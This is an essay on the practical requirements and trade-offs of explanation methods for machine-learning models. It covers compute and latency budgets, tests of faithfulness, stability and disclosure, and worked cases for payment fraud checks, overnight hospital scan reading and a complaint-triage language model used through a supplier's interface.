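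Legal deadlines leave plenty of time for computation. An American lender generally has 30 days to respond to a completed application, and a European company normally has a month to answer a GDPR request. A model that takes 10 milliseconds per forward pass can complete about 259 million passes in 30 days, enough for every method timed earlier except exact Shapley values over 30 regions. For an ordinary credit model, the main work of complying is therefore choosing the comparison group, checking that the reasons match the model and putting them into words an applicant can understand.

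## What an explanation method must satisfy to be practical

A team can turn each cost of explaining a model into a requirement and check whether a method meets it before adopting the method. Researchers have published several lists of requirements, but most describe a good explanation and leave out the work needed to produce one.

Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, ask for four properties, none of which concerns time or money. An explanation should be faithful, and it should be clear and simple enough to give insight. The method should also work on many kinds of network and answer many kinds of question.

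*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 361 papers and identifies twelve properties that an explanation should have, such as being correct, complete, short, relevant to its reader, and the same whenever the input is the same. The review also collects tests for these properties, and *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, uses several of the properties in its evaluation. The review excludes running time and set-up work because they do not directly affect the quality of an explanation.

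*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) comes closest to an engineer's checklist. It proposes that every explanation method come with a sheet of 36 items, including its computing time, its effect on the model's accuracy, its intended audience and the information it leaks.

The table combines these lists with lessons from practice.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Predictions stay the same, or the organisation accepts the loss | Run the same cases before and after the change, and count the decisions that differ |
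| No retraining or redesign | Run the method on the deployed model, with only the access the team really has |
| Latency and memory within budget | Time 1,000 explanations at the busiest load, and look at the slowest 1% |
| Faithful | Delete the top features, and compare the effect with that of deleting random ones |
| Stable on repeated runs | Explain the same 100 cases 20 times with different random seeds |
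| Understood by a named user and able to change a decision | Compare users' decisions with the score alone, with the explanation and with a meaningless explanation |
| Safe to disclose | Try to copy the model from the explanations one user could collect |
| Maintainable after updates | Explain a saved set of cases again after every update |

All three lists include faithfulness and some form of ease of understanding. Nauta and colleagues also include stability, as do Sokol and Flach, whose fact sheets are the only list to cover how much computing a method needs, loss of accuracy and disclosure. The lists cover which models a method works on, but the requirement that a team should not have to rebuild its model comes from practice, as do the requirements that an explanation should be able to change a decision and should still hold after updates.

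### Tests that a poor method can pass

A method can pass some of these tests for the wrong reason. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes several examples from a student project that looks for money laundering in simulated instant payments.

The system had 200 milliseconds for each payment. It explained only the 98 out of 2,000 payments that raised an alert, so the median time spent on explanation across all payments was zero. A team therefore has to time the explained cases separately.

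Average scores can be just as misleading. Abolfadl converted a tree-based model to another file format, which changed the average score by less than one ten-millionth. But the alert threshold was only about 0.0004, so tiny rounding differences pushed 774 of 303,129 payments over it, which increased the analysts' workload by 12%.

The project also trained a fast explainer to imitate a slow one, which cut the time per explanation from 576 to 2.4 milliseconds. Both explain an alert by pointing to related payments. The typical alert had only one payment to choose from, which any explainer would have picked, so the average overlap of 0.90 between their top five choices could not show whether the fast explainer was faithful. Abolfadl reports this as a null result. Including an explainer that chooses at random would have exposed the problem.

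An explanation method can appear stable only because its random seed is fixed. The fact sheet for LIME suggests fixing the seed, which makes explanations reproducible and helps with complaints but does not make them more accurate. A stability test therefore has to use different seeds, even if the deployed system always uses the same one. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), a study of fraud detection with a random forest, LIME needed adjusting because of its randomness, while SHAP and another method for trees worked with their default settings.

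### Testing whether an explanation changes decisions

A team has to decide who will read an explanation before testing it on people. Ras and colleagues distinguish six groups: the engineers who design networks, the developers who build applications with them, the application's owner, its users, the people whose data it processes, and outside parties such as regulators. A table of 30 scores may suit a developer but be useless to a rejected applicant.

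Few researchers test their explanation methods on the intended readers. In the review by Nauta and colleagues, 312 papers introduced a method. Of these, 22% included a study with people, and 23% of those studies, or about 16, used experts in the relevant field. A third of the 312 papers offered only convincing-looking examples as evidence that the method worked.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) provides a good template for such a test. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real orders from an online shop. They saw the order data alone, the data with the model's score, or both with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or a third method. Two further conditions used random and irrelevant explanations to check whether people react to the mere presence of an explanation. Each condition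 had 500 orders.

The researchers measured the money lost through wrong decisions. In simplified form,

loss = Σ (value of each wrongly blocked order × a) + Σ (value of each approved fraud × b)

where a and b reflect later effects, such as losing a customer or attracting more thieves. If a is 0.5 and b is 3, wrongly blocking ten $20 orders costs $100, while approving one $500 fraud costs $1,500. Accuracy would count the first analyst's errors as ten times as bad.

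An experiment with three fraud analysts found no evidence that any of three explanation methods improved their decisions beyond what the model's score achieved. *How can I choose an explainer?* had earlier reported that explanations made the same analysts more accurate, but half of the orders in its test were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality, and it did not account for the orders' value. Three analysts are too few to rule out a benefit elsewhere, but the contrast between the two results gives a company good reason to test explanations on its own staff, with a realistic mix of cases.

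### Testing disclosure and updates

An engineer can test how much explanations reveal about a model by trying to copy it, as a competitor might. Suppose one customer could collect 200 scores and their explanations in a month. The engineer trains one copy on the scores alone and another on the scores and explanations together. If the first copy matches the real model on 80% of new cases and the second on 95%, the explanations reveal a lot about the model. The organisation can then limit requests or publish less detail.

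Explanations are harder to test across model updates because they may change for a good reason. Sokol and Flach would like explanations of the same case to be comparable across training runs, but a faithful explanation has to change if the retrained network relies on different features.

*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a way to separate two causes of change. Each month, the researchers compute SHAP values for up to 2,000 payments and convert them to shares:

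share of feature i = average |φᵢ| / Σⱼ average |φⱼ|

They do this for two models, one trained once on the first three months and one retrained every month. Changes in the first model's shares can come only from the payments, while changes in the second model's shares can also come from retraining. If the purchase amount's share rises from 30% to 32% in the fixed model but to 45% in the retrained one, retraining probably caused most of the second increase. An engineer should then find out why before anyone sends customers a new list of reasons.

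The original protocol uses a fast method for trees. For a deep network that takes 10 milliseconds per forward pass, 2,000 Integrated Gradients explanations with 50 steps each would take about half an hour for each model version.

### Where the requirements conflict

**Speed and faithfulness.** Sampling methods become more accurate with more computation, but how much accuracy a team needs depends on how it uses the result. Suppose the true scores of an applicant's income and debts are 0.30 and 0.27, and 500 samples estimate each with a typical error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the estimates rank the two features correctly only about two times in three. With 8,000 samples, the error falls to 0.0125 and the ranking is correct about 19 times in 20. A lender needs the slower version if it ranks its reasons, but may be able to use the faster one if it lists both without ranking them.

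**Simplicity and completeness.** A short explanation can leave out evidence against the model's decision. Suppose a model uses 30 features to score an applicant's risk and rejects the applicant. The four strongest reasons for rejection add 0.60 to the score, and the other 26 features together subtract 0.25. An explanation that lists only the four reasons makes the case against the applicant look much stronger than it was. Adding one line for "all other factors" would correct this without making the explanation much longer.

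**Disclosure and security.** A counterfactual that gives an exact income threshold helps the applicant, but it also helps anyone who wants to copy or manipulate the model. Sokol and Flach suggest vaguer advice, such as "slightly more", but an applicant can't tell from that whether they need another £500 or £5,000. A rounded figure may be a better compromise. The organisation can also give the exact threshold to an auditor and the rounded one to the applicant.

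Explanation methods that treat the model as a black box work on almost any model, but Sokol and Flach point out that these methods add a layer between the model and the explanation, which can make the explanation less faithful.

### How the main methods compare

The table compares the main methods against these requirements, using the same settings as the earlier timings. All entries except those for computation are broad judgements, and a particular model may be an exception. The table omits probes because they detect a property rather than explain an output.

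| Method | Model and access | Forward-equivalents | Faithfulness | Repeated runs | Likely reader | Disclosure risk | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Unchanged; needs weights | 2 | Exact, but only for tiny changes | Same | Engineer | High | Repeat tests |
| Grad-CAM | Unchanged; needs weights and a convolutional network | Just over 1 | Coarse | Same | Radiologist | Low | Repeat tests |
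| Integrated Gradients | Unchanged; needs weights | 100 | Depends on baseline | Same | Engineer | Medium | Recheck baseline |
| LIME | Unchanged; needs scores | 1,000 | Approximate | Vary | Analyst | Medium | Recheck settings |
| Kernel SHAP | Unchanged; needs scores | 2,000 | Approximate; depends on baseline | Vary | Analyst | Medium | Recheck baseline |
| Counterfactual search | Unchanged; needs scores or weights | About 5,000 | Easy to check with one pass | May vary | Applicant | High | Old advice may fail |
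| Amortised explainer | Unchanged; needs a second model | About 1 | Needs its own test | Same | Depends on what it predicts | Depends on what it predicts | Retrain |
| Model's written reasoning | Unchanged; needs only the text | 0 to 0.15 | Uncertain | Vary | Anyone | Medium | Repeat tests |
| Readable model | Replaced | 0 | Exact | Same | Depends on its size | High if published | Read it again |

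No method does well in every column. The methods that need only scores take as much compute as at least 1,000 forward passes, and those that take less compute need access to the weights, a second model, or trust in the model's own explanation.

Sokol and Flach rate LIME's disclosure risk lower than the rating in the table. According to their sheet, LIME's numbers reveal almost nothing about the original model because they belong to a separate, local model. That seems too optimistic, because if the original is a linear scorecard and LIME uses its features unchanged, the local model will be nearly a copy of it.

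Some researchers combine such judgements into a single score. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) rates five explanation methods for a bank's fraud detector from 1 to 5 on seven properties, then multiplies the weighted sum of the ratings by the efficiency rating. SHAP comes first with 15.3 and counterfactuals second with 11.5. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the two methods would have tied if SHAP had been given a 3 for efficiency instead of a 4. A team may learn more by first ruling out every method that fails a fixed requirement, such as a time limit, and then testing the rest.

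### A payment check with 100 milliseconds

Suppose a payment company has to approve or block each purchase within 100 milliseconds. Fetching data and other steps take 60 milliseconds, and one forward pass of its deep network takes 10. That leaves 30 milliseconds for an explanation, as long as three more forward passes take.

An input gradient takes two passes through the network, so it fits within the time limit. LRP takes about three, which leaves no margin for a slow request. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 100 passes, and even with batching it might need 0.1 seconds, more than three times the limit.

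The input gradient meets the time limit, but it may not be faithful because it is zero wherever a feature's effect has levelled off. If the fraud score stops rising at ten purchases an hour, the gradient gives no weight to a thief's 40 purchases in an hour.

The company can avoid this problem by making the decision first and explaining it afterwards. Nobody reads an explanation within 30 milliseconds anyway. If the company handles 100 payments a second and sends 1% to analysts, the number of parallel workers (processors that each compute one explanation at a time) is

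workers = 100 × 0.01 × 10 seconds = 10

Ten would be busy all the time, and a queue would build up whenever several cases arrived together, so 13 might be more realistic. Explaining every payment would take 1,000.

The analysts cost far more than the processors. If each review takes one minute, 60 analysts must be working at any moment. The share of payments under review matters just as much. At the shop studied by Amarasinghe and colleagues, about 15% of orders had scores in the range that analysts reviewed. At that rate, the payment company would need 150 workers and 900 analysts.

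Other designs also limit some explanations to certain cases. *A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) proposes running SHAP only for transactions above a risk threshold, to keep the response time below 50 milliseconds. Mestre and colleagues recommend SHAP for every payment because their bank uses boosted trees. They recommend counterfactuals only for disputed or reviewed payments, and would also extract general rules once a week for auditors.

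Stripe's *How we built it* describes a fraud detector, Radar, that works within this time limit, assessing more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in less than 100 milliseconds. In mid-2022 Stripe replaced boosted trees and a deep network with a deep network alone, and accepted that its scores would be harder to explain. Businesses can still see some of the features that contributed to a payment being declined, along with a map and a list of related payments. The map and list help a business judge the payment itself, which may be what it needs most, though they do not explain the network.

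A simpler model makes sense if it catches nearly as much fraud. Even a small loss can rule it out. Stripe estimated that removing the trees from its old model, with no other change, would have reduced the share of fraud it caught by 1.5%, which it considered unacceptable. Boosted trees are a possible compromise, since TreeSHAP explained a single prediction in 3.3 milliseconds in Tolay's test. For ordinary approved payments, the company can skip the explanation if its logs allow it to produce one later.

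### A hospital that reads scans in batches

A hospital that processes 1,000 scans overnight has far more time. In eight hours, one processor can spend 28.8 seconds on each scan, enough for 2,880 forward passes at 10 milliseconds each. LIME and Kernel SHAP with one blank reference image both fit within that limit. Random masking with 4,000 masks needs a second processor. Kernel SHAP with 100 reference images would need about 70 processors, so even a loose deadline rules out some settings.

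If the network checks for five findings, the radiologist needs a separate heatmap for each. Methods that alter the image can produce all five from the same forward passes, because each pass returns five scores. Integrated Gradients needs a separate backward pass for each finding at every step, so its computation rises from the equivalent of 100 forward passes to 300, which still takes only three seconds per scan.

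Since several methods fit the budget, the hospital should choose based on faithfulness and the needs of the person reading the explanation. Engineers can first run the deletion and randomisation tests on a few hundred scans and drop any method that fails. A radiologist mainly needs to know where to look, so a heatmap with a few dozen regions may be more useful than one that scores every pixel. An engineer who suspects that the network uses the word "portable" on the image needs finer detail.

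The hospital then has to find out whether the heatmaps improve diagnoses, and a small trial may not be enough. Suppose 20 radiologists see only the scores, 20 others also see heatmaps, and each reads 50 scans. If the network is wrong on 10 of the scans, each group makes 200 decisions about wrong advice. If the radiologists overrule about half of that advice, chance alone typically produces a difference of about five percentage points between the groups. The trial could easily miss a seven-point fall in the share of wrong advice overruled, the drop Senoner and colleagues observed among radiologists with heatmaps.

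If a concept bottleneck model is about as accurate on the hospital's own scans, it may be the better choice, because the radiologist can correct the concepts it predicts. The comparison should include scans from machines not represented in the training data.

The hospital can do without explanations if the software only changes the order in which radiologists read the scans. They will examine every scan anyway, and a reason for its place in the queue will rarely affect the diagnosis. The hospital can also show the heatmaps only to its engineers if a trial finds that radiologists do just as well with the score alone.

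### A language model without access to its weights

Suppose a company uses a language model through a supplier's interface to decide which customer complaints are urgent. The company can't access the model's weights or activations, so it can't use gradients or probes. It can change the wording of a complaint and see whether the decision changes, or read the explanation the model generates.

At one cent per call, LIME costs $10 per complaint, while a written reason costs about a cent but may not be faithful, so neither is satisfactory alone. The company can combine the two by asking the model which sentence mattered most and then testing the answer. Because the model's answers can vary randomly, the company runs each of three versions five times: the original complaint, the complaint without that sentence, and the complaint without another sentence chosen at random.

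If the model calls the complaint urgent in all five original runs and all five runs without the random sentence, but in only one run without the sentence it named, the named sentence probably mattered. If removing the named sentence changes nothing, the model may have given a false reason, or another sentence may contain the same information. The engineer can test the second possibility by removing both the named sentence and the one that may repeat it.

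This takes 16 calls per complaint, including the request for a reason. For 1,000 complaints a day, that would cost $160 a day, compared with $10 for the original answers. Testing only the 20 complaints that employees dispute would cost $3.20. Employees should read the reasons before customers do, because the reasons may repeat confidential instructions from the prompt.

The supplier may also change the model, so the company should keep about 50 old complaints and rerun the test on them every week. That costs $8 and would reveal a large change in the reasons, though probably not a small one.

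A model that counts words is worth trying if the company has a few thousand complaints that employees have already sorted. If that model isn't accurate enough, the company could run an open language model itself and compute input gradients.

The law may require a company to give the actual reasons for decisions such as loans. For these decisions, the company can use a language model only to extract facts from documents, and make the decision with a scorecard. An employee can check the extracted income against a payslip, and the scorecard shows the exact reasons for the result.

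The company doesn't need an explanation when an employee can judge the output directly. If the model drafts a reply to a complaint, the employee can check its facts and tone and rewrite it without knowing why the model produced those words.
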